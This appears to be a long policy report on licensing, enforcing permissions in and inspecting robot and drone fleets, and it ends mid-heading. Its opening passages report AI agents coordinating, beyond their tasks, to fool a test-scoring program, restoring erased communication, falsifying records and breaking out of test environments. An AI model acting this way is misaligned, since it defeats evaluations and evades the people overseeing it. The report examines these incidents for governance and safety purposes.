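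No human told the agents to carry out the attack. Their messages and written reasoning show that they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test, and searched Hugging Face's systems for clues about how that program worked. They also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Even so, of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

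The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that METR could trace back to that one agent, directly or through others. Because the results would help the rest, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. Together, the agents reached several goals that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

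On 6 July, OpenAI replaced a system that earlier agents had used to leave each other messages, which erased the messages, but agents launched from 7 July onwards were communicating again by the next day. The attack faded after a large share of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. METR could not establish why they stopped, so their disappearance is not evidence that a safeguard worked. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

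About 95 percent of the attackers ran the same research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The high participation rate is therefore closer to the shared flaw in the calculation above than to hundreds of separate decisions. But the agents were also reading each other's requests, and the figures don't show how much of the participation came from the common model and how much from the messages. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included cooperation with other agents in certain cases, which may explain part of the participation. METR did not investigate this.

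METR's counts are more reliable than its explanations. Its team had six days on site and far more text than it could read, so it relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, although every case METR found was a small trial. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered.

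Agents from large developers have also misbehaved at times other than July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. That total covers much more than coordination between agents.

No robot moved during the July incident, and several things that made it possible would be harder to repeat with robots. A company can start thousands of copies of a software agent in a day, but it has to buy each robot. A failed attempt to enter a computer system may go unnoticed, while a robot in the wrong corridor is easy to see. Robots also fail often. If each step of a plan were as difficult as the household tasks in Figure's recent trial, where 56 percent of attempts succeeded, a five-step plan would work about 6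 percent of the time.

The test conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and the main model was never meant for release. The impossible tasks are less unusual than they sound, though. A robot often gets an order it can't carry out because a door is locked or a part is missing.

The incident is most relevant to the planning software that directs the robots. The agents that assign tasks to a fleet are the same general kind of program as those in the incident, and they too may share storage or other systems through which they could exchange messages. An operator can't assume that its agents are isolated just because it intended them to be. No one has yet tested whether agents in charge of real machines would cooperate against their instructions, or how much harm they could do with machines that fail so often.

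### License the operator, the software or the fleet

The simplest answer is to license the operator, as the American waivers for flying several drones already do. An operator has an address and assets, and an authority can order it to stop. In July, OpenAI ran all the agents, so an operator's licence would have named the right party. It might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had not authorised the coordination that led to it.

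This answer is weaker when several companies are involved. The clinic's delivery needed a courier, a drone company and a robot company, and each could truthfully say that it had done its own part properly. A law could require every joint task to have a lead operator that answers for the others, as a main contractor does for its subcontractors. The courier would then be responsible for whichever companies its agent hired. It would probably hire fewer unfamiliar firms, which would be safer but make it harder for new companies to find work. It would also need an automatic way to check permits, since its agent chooses partners within seconds.

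Licensing the software that coordinates the machines would deal better with shared flaws. One supplier may serve fifty operators, and an examiner could test its software with thousands of simulated robots before any operator installed it. China's new list controls swarm technology for legged robots, but only when it is exported.

The July incident is a strong argument against relying only on a licence for coordinating software. The agents communicated through systems that OpenAI had set up for other purposes, which such a licence would not have covered. Some groups of machines have no central coordinator. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple robots modelled on termites built large structures without one.

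Testing would be difficult as well, because a network's behaviour depends on who has joined it. Two developers might have to test their agents together and reveal trade secrets in the process. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could arrange such tests. A strict approval process could also leave only two or three products on the market, so more robots would share each flaw.

The remaining option is to license what the fleet can do as a whole, whoever owns it. This comes closest to regulating the actual danger, but the number of machines is a poor measure of that danger. If 1,000 pavement robots were spread evenly over a round city of 500 square kilometres and travelled at 1.5 metres per second, about five could reach the centre within ten minutes, even in a straight line. With 1,000 drones flying at 20 metres per second, about 900 could. A useful limit would have to combine the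 number of machines with their speed, weight and load.

Licensing rules also have to specify which machines count together. If the limit is 100 drones per owner, ten companies with 90 drones each need no licence, even if the same agent controls all 900. It would be better to count machines as one fleet if a single agent, account or software update can direct them all. Whoever runs the shared agent would then need a licence for 900 drones.

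Counting by command would also cover robot makers. A maker that can send an update to 5,000 robots has power over all of them, even though it operates none. Makers can fairly object that their customers run the machines day to day, but if an intruder gets into the update system, the maker's security matters more than any customer's. The rule would need to exempt weak machines, or it would treat a maker of a million robot vacuum cleaners as more dangerous than a large drone company.

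Some rules can apply to a whole network even if no one has a complete list of its members. Hammond and colleagues mention stock exchanges, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. An authority could require a similar halt when many machines in one area behave abnormally. Each machine would need a safe way to stop, as it would if a supplier cut off its model.

On balance, the operator should hold the licence, because it is the party an authority can find and punish. The combined capability of the systems it commands should determine whether it needs a licence and how strict the conditions are. Suppliers of shared software should have separate duties to test it and fix flaws, since an operator can do little about a fault in a program that fifty other companies also use.

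Unauthorised coordination remains the hardest case, because no applicant can describe in advance a network that its agents will form by themselves. The licence can list who may give the machines orders and require the machines to reject orders from anyone else. That condition depends on how well a robot can tell where an order came from, and it does not protect against an approved agent passing on another agent's request as its own.

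## Enforcing permissions inside the machine

A permit condition such as "take orders only from hospital staff" has no effect on a robot until someone builds a check for it. Suppose a hospital's permit for a medicine-delivery robot allows one approved version of the software, the corridors on two floors, a top speed of 1 metre per second, and orders from the hospital's staff and AI agents. The software check has to come first, because altered software could skip all the others.

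### Proving which software a robot has loaded

In attestation, a device sends a report, signed by its own hardware, of the software it has loaded. Many computers do this with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and resists tampering. For the hospital robot, the steps would be:

1. As the robot starts, each piece of software measures the next one before running it. The measurement is a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The chip combines the hashes in registers that software can add to but can't overwrite.
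2. A verifier, perhaps a server that the robot's maker or a regulator runs, sends the robot a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the register values and the random number with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the number and whether the key belongs to a genuine chip. It then compares the measurements with its list of approved software.
5. If they match, the verifier issues a credential that expires after, say, ten minutes. The robot shows it to the fleet software or an electronic door, and has to repeat the procedure to renew it.

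The random number stops an attacker from replaying a report that the robot made before the tampering, as *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains. The expiring credential comes from *TPM-Attest* (2026), a design for keeping cheats out of PC games, but a robot could use one in the same way. IETF's *RFC 9334*, which sets out common terms for attestation, calls this the passport model. In the alternative, the background-check model, the door would pass the robot's report to the verifier and wait for an answer. That gives a more current result but fails when the network is down.

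Attestation doesn't stop altered software from running. *TPMSpy* (2026) distinguishes measured boot, which only records what a computer loads, from verified boot, which lets only known software run. With measured boot alone, a tampered robot can't get a credential but still starts and moves, so a thief could drive it into a crowd. A robot therefore also needs either verified boot or motors that stay off without a valid credential.

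Even a perfect report proves only that the robot loaded approved files. A hash can identify a learned model but can't show how that model will behave in a crowded corridor. If the approved version has a flaw, every robot running it will still pass the check, and an intruder who takes over a running program may leave the measured files unchanged. The report also doesn't identify who is giving the orders. If the robot's planner runs on a supplier's server, the supplier can replace the planner without changing anything in the robot's report. The server could attest to its own software, but someone would have to approve that software too.

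Keeping the approved list current would also take work. If the hospital fine-tunes the robot's model on recordings of its own corridors, the hash changes, and the verifier will reject the new version until someone approves it.

#### When the evidence is too old

Attestation results also go out of date. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) studied an emergency vehicle that asks a traffic signal for right of way. They simulated the vehicle's movement but used a real roadside computer with a TPM. If the vehicle is 150 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, the computer has at most ten seconds to decide. It may grant the request only if its own software passes attestation, the attestation evidence is recent enough and the decision comes in time.

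A check that ignored age and delay accepted every combination of distance, speed and evidence age. The full check refused a quarter of them, always because the evidence was too old. That is partly because the researchers set the age limit equal to the time left to decide, so any late decision also counted as stale. The advice to attest more often is still useful, because an operator can do so by changing a setting, without buying new hardware.

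The TPM in this test protected the roadside computer, and the check does not address cases where someone has replaced an approved vehicle's firmware. Robots could have a similar gap if their main computer has a security chip but the small controllers beside the joints don't.

### Checking who gave the order

Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's AI agent for insulin, and that agent asks the pharmacy's agent to send the robot. If the robot accepts any command from the pharmacy's agent, an intruder who controls that agent can send the robot anywhere. A safer design gives each agent a capability token, a signed permission for that agent to do one thing with one resource.

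*AgentCap* (2026) uses a token that names the agent, action, resource and stated purpose, and sets an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. A gateway between the agent and the machine checks that the token is genuine, has not expired or been revoked, and has calls remaining. It also checks that the right agent is presenting the token and that the request matches it.

An agent that delegates may pass on only part of what it has. If *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed, the new token (marked ′) must satisfy

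*a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.*

If the hospital's agent holds permission for ten trips with robot 7 until 18:00, it can give the pharmacy's agent three trips until 17:00, but not eleven trips or a different robot. Because *d* falls with each delegation, every chain eventually ends.

These inequalities limit each new token separately. The hospital's agent could give five other agents ten trips each, and every token would satisfy the rule even though together they allow fifty. The gateway must also count trips across all tokens that come from the same original permission. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) includes shared limits among the things authorisation systems need to track.

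Tokens can also show whom an agent is acting for. *AI Identity* (2026) describes tokens that name the user and the agent in separate fields, so the receiving service can check both. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends preserving the whole chain of delegation, from the responsible person or institution to whoever finally carries out the task.

This solves only part of the problem of an approved agent passing on another agent's request as its own. The chain records who granted permission, but not who suggested the action. If a stranger's message persuades the pharmacy's agent to send the robot to a side door, the agent may use its own valid token, and every signature will be correct. In the July incident at OpenAI, tokens might have kept agents away from some systems, but they would not have stopped agents with overlapping rights from influencing one another. Narrow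 permissions help because they limit what a misled agent can do.

Vague orders are another difficulty. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes turning each request into explicit rules that a person can review. "Clear the corridor" might become "move unattended trolleys to the storeroom, but no medical equipment", and a reviewer could notice if the exception for medical equipment was missing. For riskier actions, an identity service can ask the user to approve the request on their phone. That works for a few requests a day, but a nurse who gets fifty will probably start approving them without reading them.

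*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also proposes linking permissions to safety evidence. If the hospital had tested its robot with last month's model, installing a new model could automatically reduce the permitted speed until somebody repeated the tests. This would handle monthly updates better than a permit that doesn't change with the evidence, although someone would still have to decide which changes invalidate which tests.

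Different companies' systems can't yet exchange these permissions reliably. *AI Identity* reports that a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and industry guidance both identify the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a barrier to adoption. A governance framework for AI agents, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what their agents can reach and to keep people accountable for them, but it is not law. Until there is a common format, a hospital can enforce delegation within its own systems much more easily than across a chain that includes a courier and a drone company.

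### From a permitted command to a safe motion

Once the gateway has accepted the sender, it can compare the command with the permit. For example, it would allow the robot to take a 3-kilogram box to a ward on a permitted floor at 1 metre per second, but reject a trip to the car park. But the robot model then produces many movements a second that never pass through the gateway, and any of them could cause the robot to hit someone.

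Industrial robots have safety controls that work independently of the program directing the task. A separate controller reads its own sensors and can slow the motors or cut their power, whatever commands the AI model sends. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, covers these functions, and ISO revised it in 2025.

One method keeps a minimum distance between the robot and any person. In simplified form, the distance is

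*S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + m,*

where *v_h* is the person's walking speed, *v_r* the robot's speed, *t_r* the controller's reaction time, *t_s* the robot's stopping time, *b* its braking distance and *m* a margin for sensor error. With a usual walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes over 0.2 metres in 0.4 seconds needs 1.1 metres plus the margin. If it moves at 2 metres per second and brakes equally hard, it needs about 2.4 metres. Another method allows contact but limits force. ISO's limits for steady pressure include 140 newtons on the chest and 65 on the face.

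Safety controllers are reliable, but they sometimes fail. A common target, performance level d, is less than one dangerous failure of the safety function per million hours. Like Europe's target for drones, this is a rate per hour, so 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year could meet it and still have almost two such failures a year. Most would probably hurt nobody, because a person would also have to be in the way at the time.

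The controller has no information about the purpose of a task. It may stop the robot from running into a nurse, but it will let the robot carry the wrong medicine, or a bomb, as long as it moves at a safe speed. Like an operating permit, the controller protects much better against accidents than against deliberate misuse.

### Testing planners in simulated homes

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) used 125 scenarios in simulated homes, with no real robots, to test whether robot planners keep to their permissions. In one example, a robot has to find a mug but needs a supervisor's approval to open a cabinet. A planner that opens the cabinet without asking breaks the rules, even if it completes the task.

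The scenarios fell into five groups of 25: restricted actions, worsening conditions, recovery from faults, software upgrades during a task, and human orders to stop or change the task. About a fifth of the scenarios contained dilemmas in which no action satisfied every rule. The governance score combines results from all five groups, and the best possible score is 1.

| Planner | Governance score | Tasks completed | Human overrides obeyed |
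|---|---|---|---|
| Task planner with a permission filter | 0.944 | 69.6% | 100% |
| Chooses actions the robot seems able to perform | 0.723 | 89.6% | 0% |
| Writes code to control the robot | 0.636 | 88.0% | 40% |
| Considers only task success | 0.577 | 89.6% | 0% |

The other planners' success rates include tasks they completed by breaking rules, so it is unfair to compare them directly with the filtered planner's rate, which is 20 percentage points lower. In the override group, the planner that considered only success completed all 25 tasks and obeyed none of the human orders. The filtered planner completed 52 percent, which is unsurprising because obeying a supervisor can mean leaving a task unfinished. Its more serious weakness was in adapting its plan after upgrades, for which it scored only 0.32, although it detected every upgrade and never broke the new permissions.

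Qin and colleagues wrote the rules, the scoring system and the filtered planner. The planner's filter checks for much of what the score measures, so it is unsurprising that this planner won. The other planners either were simplified imitations of published designs or had no permission checks. The paper also gives two figures for how often the code-writing planner got around a restriction, about 30 percent in the description and 0.92 times per scenario in the results.

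The experiment is evidence of a gap in ordinary testing, since planners with almost the same task success differed widely in how they treated permissions. It didn't test fleets, or whether rules that work in simulation also work in a real building. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown a high score predicts fewer problems in real use.

### RAND's technical mandates

Permission checks fail if an attacker can replace the software that performs them. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper, suggest design rules to prevent mass hijackings, and would vary them with a robot's abilities and setting. They explain the benefit of each rule but discuss costs and enforcement only in general terms. The main rules have these drawbacks:

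| Rule | Benefit | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update software only at authorised wired stations | No updates during work; harder to install malware remotely | Operators must install and guard stations; robots in the field wait for urgent fixes | A compromised station can infect every robot that uses it |
| Accept wireless commands only from authorised controllers | Keeps out strangers within radio range | Someone must manage keys for every robot; fewer online services | A stolen key or account gives an intruder control |
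| Limit speed, range of motion and torque | Collisions and grips do less harm | Slower work; some heavy tasks become impossible | New software can remove a software limit; a weak robot can still carry something dangerous |
| Fit receivers for keep-away signals | Robots avoid places such as refineries | Sites must run transmitters, and makers must agree on a signal | Owners can remove receivers; false signals can block honest robots |
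| Provide a remote safe shutdown | People can stop a faulty or hijacked robot | Makers must design and test a safe stop for each type of machine | Whoever controls the channel can stop the whole fleet |

The wired-update rule would suit a hospital robot that charges every night much better than a farm drone in a remote field, because the robot would rarely wait more than a day for a fix. Limits on strength are more dependable if the maker builds them into the hardware, because no update can make a small motor stronger. But the maker then has to produce different machines for different jobs.

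Encryption alone does not secure the wireless link. The Unitree robots in the September 2025 attack encrypted their Bluetooth messages, but IEEE Spectrum reported that the keys were built into the software and had already become public. A mandate would have to require a different key for each robot and a way to replace stolen keys.

The wireless rule could also weaken the controls that AI suppliers already have. If a robot couldn't receive data from the supplier that hosts its planner, the operator would have to run the planner on board, where the supplier couldn't refuse requests. Vermeer and colleagues themselves count powerful onboard computing among the features of the most dangerous robots. An authority could approve the supplier's server as a permitted source, but anyone who broke into that server could then send data to the robots.

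#### The shutdown channel as a target

Vermeer and colleagues say a failing robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then move to a safe place and wait for repair. A drone with nowhere to land might have to choose where to crash. How a robot receives the order to stop is as important as these priorities.

A machine can be designed to keep working until it receives a valid stop signal, but an attacker can then keep a hijacked drone in the air by jamming its radio. A machine can instead be designed to stop unless it keeps receiving fresh permission, as with the ten-minute credential. Jamming or an ordinary network failure could then halt a legitimate fleet.

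The second design is generally safer for slow robots indoors, where an unnecessary stop is mostly an inconvenience. Ten minutes may be too long for faster machines, because a pavement robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel 900 metres before its permission expired, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second could cover 12 kilometres. But a shorter period makes it more likely that a brief network fault will ground every drone at once. An authority could use a separate key for each district, so that a thief with one key couldn't stop a whole country's machines. It could also require two people to approve a larger shutdown, though both precautions would slow down a real emergency stop.

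These rules don't constrain someone who builds a robot to evade them. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that legitimate makers may follow the wording of a ban while evading its purpose. They also doubt that inspections could keep up with very large numbers of robots.

### DJI's no-fly zones

The Chinese drone maker DJI voluntarily introduced geofencing, an enforced limit on where its drones could fly, in 2013 and withdrew it years later. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map and would not enter restricted airspace. Gizmodo's *DJI Stops Automatically Blocking Drone Flights Over Airports and Military Bases* puts DJI's share of American hobby drone sales at an estimated 90 percent.

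Pilots with a legitimate reason could ask DJI to unlock a zone, so the manufacturer was effectively running an access tier for airspace. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance* gave emergency services a sample letter to put on their own letterhead. A letterhead is weak evidence by itself, as GAO's forged licences for radioactive material showed.

On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing the no-fly zones on most of its drones in the United States with warnings (DJI, 2025). Pilots near restricted airspace now see a warning in the app and decide for themselves whether to fly there. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and parts of the EU a year earlier.

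DJI had practical reasons. About half of American urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so someone inspecting a roof might need approval from the FAA and then from DJI, according to DroneXL (2025). The company had kept staff on call around the clock to handle requests. Rescue teams complained of delays, though DJI knew of no documented case in which a delay had caused a death. DJI's map also differed from the FAA's in places. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor", who could, for example, disable the GPS.

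Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of global policy, warned that the change could have an "enormous impact", particularly among pilots who know little about airspace rules, according to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*. He and Welsh may both be right. Geofencing provided poor security because a determined attacker could bypass it, but it was still a reasonable safety measure because it may have stopped careless beginners.

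Little public evidence shows how many careless flights geofencing prevented. Dedrone, which sells drone-detection systems, counted more than 12,600 drones in no-fly zones around American events in 2024, 8 percent more than the year before, according to Commercial UAV News (2025). DJI was still enforcing its zones then, so many drones either got past them or were never subject to them. But the count leaves out the flights that geofencing blocked. DJI says its European change produced "no evidence of increased risk" but gives no figures.

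American regulators had no geofencing rule to stop DJI from removing its no-fly zones. Hunterbrook's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS* quotes the FAA as saying that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers". One company could therefore remove the limit from most of the country's hobby drones as soon as their owners accepted an update. The FCC later added foreign-made drones to its Covered List (Akin Gump, 2026), but that doesn't restore the no-fly zones on drones people already own.

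A legal requirement would have made the zones harder to remove, but the government would have had to maintain an accurate map and unlock zones quickly for rescuers. If a permit depends on a limit inside the machine, the law should require the maker to get official approval before removing that limit. The authority also needs a way to find out if the maker, or an owner with the right tools, removes it without approval.

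## Monitoring and inspecting licensed fleets

Suppose a company tells a city that it operates 10,000 delivery robots, and that all of them are registered, stay on approved streets, run approved software and take commands only from the company's planner. It also says it has reported everything that went wrong. The city has to check each of these claims and find out whether anyone else is operating robots without a licence.

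| Claim | Main evidence | Can the city check it remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines exist | Register of serial numbers, sales and customs records | Partly: the records cover only machines that somebody declared |
| Where they are | Radio broadcasts and telemetry (data a machine sends about its position, state and actions) | Mostly, if the machines report honestly |
| What software they run | Attestation, the signed report of what a robot has loaded | Mostly for the main computer, rarely for the small controllers beside the joints |
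| Who commands them | A log of signed orders and permissions | Partly: the log identifies the sender, but not whoever influenced the sender |
| What they did | Event recorders, incident reports, other people's cameras | Partly: few sensors reveal what is in a closed box |
| Whether unlicensed machines exist | Sightings, radio detection, purchase records, tip-offs | No, unless the machine transmits or somebody notices it |

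Inspectors have to check some things in person. They have to open a robot to find a second radio or a stronger motor, and walk through a warehouse to find unregistered machines. Remote evidence also depends on the signals coming from the right machine. Someone could remove a robot's original computer and leave it running on a shelf, where it would keep sending valid reports while a different computer controlled the robot. Export officials visit buyers for much the same reason.

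### Remote ID

Most drones in the United States must broadcast Remote ID, a radio message that the FAA compares to a licence plate. At least once a second, the drone sends the time, the pilot's position, and its own serial number, position, altitude and speed. People nearby can receive the message on a phone over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Owners can fit an older drone with a separate module, which sends the take-off point instead of the pilot's position. Drones without built-in Remote ID or a module may fly only in areas that the FAA has set aside. Recreational drones of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less are generally exempt.

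The FAA originally wanted drones to report over the internet as well as by radio broadcast, but its final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), dropped the internet requirement. A drone's message is therefore received only if there is a receiver nearby. A receiver maker estimated the range at about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) in cities and suburbs and 7 (13 km) in the countryside, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by three universities for the FAA. Even at the rural range with no obstructions, covering the 48 contiguous states would take roughly 15,000 receivers. A follow-on study used 166 receivers at 64 locations, according to DroneXL (2026).

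A receiver also can't verify that the message is true. Most broadcasts carry no digital signature, so someone with a cheap transmitter can fake the signal of a drone that isn't there.

#### What police can do with the signal

A police officer who sees a drone over a stadium can use a phone to read its Remote ID broadcast and find the pilot in the car park. If the pilot has left, the officer needs the owner's name, which the broadcast doesn't include. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that police had to request it from one of 25 FAA agents, who also helped investigate drug smuggling. The agents typically replied within 48 hours, but most of the flights in ASSURE's study lasted less than 35 minutes. All seven police agencies GAO asked said relying on an agent would significantly delay their response. The tribal, state and local forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID.

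Access has improved since then. By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration, and in March it showed police at a conference how to use an app for these lookups. GAO now considers its recommendations on both points implemented. But the Justice Department chose not to join the system, and GAO had received no confirmation that the Department of Homeland Security had finished its own app, which was due in August 2025. The conference demonstration is weak evidence that an officer on patrol can get the registrant's name within minutes.

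#### How many drones comply

In April 2025, 50 percent of commercial drone registrations and 31 percent of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, according to figures the FAA gave ASSURE. These figures don't measure how many drones were broadcasting in flight, because drones without the equipment may not be in use and listed equipment may not work properly. In tests reported by DroneDJ (2024), the drone-tracking company SkySafe found that 43 percent of the Parrot drones it detected sent identifiers that didn't meet the standard. It also found that updates to DJI's Mini 3 and Mini 4 Pro switched off Remote ID when the drones used their standard batteries. Flying them that way was lawful for hobbyists but not for commercial pilots.

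A later count suggests that some heavier commercial drones are poorly registered. In December 2025 the aviation lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht checked 7,459 aircraft from four makers in the FAA's older registry, and published his data on Rupprecht Law. For 4,612 of them, or 62 percent, the registered serial number did not match any Remote ID code he could find for the maker or for a separate module. He had chosen the makers he deals with most, and asked readers to check his work. The mismatched drones may still have been broadcasting, since some owners had probably registered the number on the airframe instead of the one in the broadcast. Police who received such a broadcast might not be able to trace the owner.

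Receivers alone can't measure how many drones are silent. An authority could put radar beside some receivers and compare the detections. If radar found 100 drones that should be broadcasting and the receivers picked up 70 of them, about 30 percent were silent or faulty.

The FAA says it can't directly track how many recreational drones are active, and its estimates for 2025 range from 0.41 million to 1.93 million. One reason for the uncertainty is that hobbyists register once for all their drones, whereas commercial operators must register each one. A regulator of robot fleets should require each robot to be registered, as the commercial rule does for drones, since inspectors can't take a proper sample from an incomplete list.

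The FAA penalises few pilots compared with the number of drones. FAA (2026) lists fines for 18 operations conducted between 2023 and 2025, and action against eight pilots' licences in 2025. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* found that a significant share of flights near airports went above the heights on the FAA's maps. Some of those pilots may have had special permission, so these figures don't show how many offences went unpunished.

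Finding unlicensed drones that don't broadcast requires other methods. In July 2026 the government issued rules that let trained state and local police detect, track and disable drones that pose a credible threat to places such as prisons and major events, according to Mondaq's *Latest FCC, DOJ, DHS Actions On Drones Indicate An Increased Focus* (2026). Previously only certain federal agencies could do so. AVweb's *FAA Tightens Drone Enforcement* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has also put $115 million towards counter-drone equipment and planning for major events. These measures may protect venues such as stadiums, but they won't find robots stored indoors.

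#### Broadcast or network reporting

Large fleets need more than a local broadcast. Aircraft broadcast their positions over long distances with a system called ADS-B, but the FAA generally bars drones from transmitting on it because large numbers of them could overload the frequencies. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), the FAA wanted a new two-way system for drones and other aircraft but had not set clear technical milestones for one.

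A robot company usually has a network connection to its machines and could forward their positions to the authority. This would cover the whole fleet, including robots indoors, but the company could edit the data before sending it. A broadcast from the robot itself has a short range but reaches nearby receivers directly. The city should require both for robots in public places and compare them at a few street corners. If a robot broadcasts in front of a school while the company's feed places it in the depot, inspectors can start by investigating that mismatch.

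### Event recorders and incident reports

Position data can show that a robot stood beside a fire exit for ten minutes but not why. Authorities get evidence of why a driverless car acted as it did from recorders in the car and the company's written reports.

California requires driverless cars offered to the public, for sale or as a service, to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The company must keep the data for three years in a form that nobody can overwrite. UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, requires a simpler log of events, such as the system switching on or prompting the driver to take over. This log usually shows whether a person or the software was driving, but not why the software steered as it did.

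Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, has ordered companies to report certain crashes if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A version of the order that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes and let them report many lesser ones monthly. The reports help NHTSA spot a repeated fault, but they don't include the total distance each fleet drove, so they can't by themselves show which company's cars crash more often. They also leave out near misses.

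An authority needs the right to collect recordings as well as written reports, because a report can omit what a recording shows. A Cruise car recorded its 2023 crash in San Francisco, but the company's early written reports to NHTSA left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024. In November, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000.

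For robots that take orders from AI agents, a recording of the last 30 seconds would often be too short, because the decision to send a hospital robot down the wrong corridor, for example, may have come from another agent an hour earlier. Orders take up little space. At 1,000 orders a day and one kilobyte per record, a year's orders fit in 365 megabytes. The robot could keep those for a year or more, along with software versions and permissions, and save video only from the minutes around a fall, a collision or an emergency stop.

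The log also has to reveal later changes. One method uses hashes, as attestation does. The recorder computes each one from the new entry and the previous hash:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).*

If the robot sends its newest hash to the authority every hour, the company can't later rewrite an entry without producing a hash that differs from the authority's copy. The hash reveals nothing about the robot's work, so the company can keep the log itself until somebody has a reason to read it. But this protects an entry only after the robot has sent the hash, and it can't show whether the robot recorded an event accurately or left it out.

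### Two hundred false alarms a day

The authority could try to catch problems sooner by having software watch the telemetry. Suppose 10,000 robots run 20 hours a day, and the software raises one false alarm per 1,000 robot-hours (an invented rate). For a single robot, that is one false alarm every 50 days. For the fleet it is

*10,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 200 false alarms a day.*

If monitoring software raises 200 alarms a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews take 50 hours a day and require seven people on eight-hour shifts. If there is one real breach a week and the software catches nine in ten, only about one alarm in 1,550 is real. The reviewers could work for weeks without seeing a real one, and would probably start closing alarms without looking closely.

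Requiring two separate signs of trouble would reduce the workload. Suppose one program monitors positions and another monitors software reports, each with the false-alarm rate above. If their errors were independent, both would give a false alarm for the same robot in the same hour only about once every five days, but the pair would catch 81 percent of real breaches instead of 90. Their errors wouldn't be fully independent, because a network failure could set off both programs on thousands of robots. It would make sense to treat alarms that start together as one event.

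The operator should review the alarms first, since it knows its robots and can stop them, but it has a reason to dismiss inconvenient ones. The authority could test whether the operator reports breaches by staging some, much as GAO's investigators posed as buyers of radioactive material. If the authority secretly had ten robots leave their permitted area and the operator reported four, the authority could roughly estimate the share of breaches that go unreported.

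### How many robots to inspect

Inspectors can't open 10,000 robots every month, so they have to choose a sample. Let *N* be the number of robots in the fleet, *d* the number that someone has altered and *n* the number that inspectors examine. If they choose at random, each altered robot has a chance of *1 − n/N* of escaping inspection. The chance that all of them escape is approximately

*(1 − n/N)^d.*

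The authority decides what risk of missing every altered robot it will accept, and calls this *β*. Setting the expression equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives

*n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).*

This slightly overstates the number of inspections needed. It treats the escapes as independent, but each altered robot that escapes takes up one of the uninspected places, which leaves fewer for the others. For a fleet of 10,000 and a *β* of 5 percent, the results are:

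| Altered robots | Share of the fleet | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | About 60 |
| 50 | 0.5% | About 582 |
| 5 | 0.05% | About 4,507 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 |

At an hour each, 582 inspections would take one person about 73 working days. Sampling is therefore a practical way to catch a company that secretly raises the speed limit on hundreds of robots to save time, but it is nearly useless for catching an employee who alters one robot for an attack.

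The formula makes several assumptions that a dishonest operator would try to break:

- The list of robots is complete. If the company keeps 20 more in an undeclared depot, no sample from the list will include them.
- The operator can't predict or influence the choice. Inspectors should draw the serial numbers themselves, and not accept whichever robots happen to be charging near the door.
- Nobody restores an altered robot before the inspector reaches it.
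- The inspector recognises every altered robot. If each inspection catches only 80 percent of alterations, the 582 inspections become about 727.

Spreading inspections over time helps inspectors find lasting alterations. If they examine a fresh random sample of 60 robots each month and 50 robots in the fleet stay altered all year, the chance of finding at least one altered robot is 26 percent in the first month and about 97 percent by the end of the year. This takes 720 inspections a year, more than the 582 in a single yearly visit, but the yearly visit would miss robots that someone altered the following week.

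### What nuclear and chemical inspectors count

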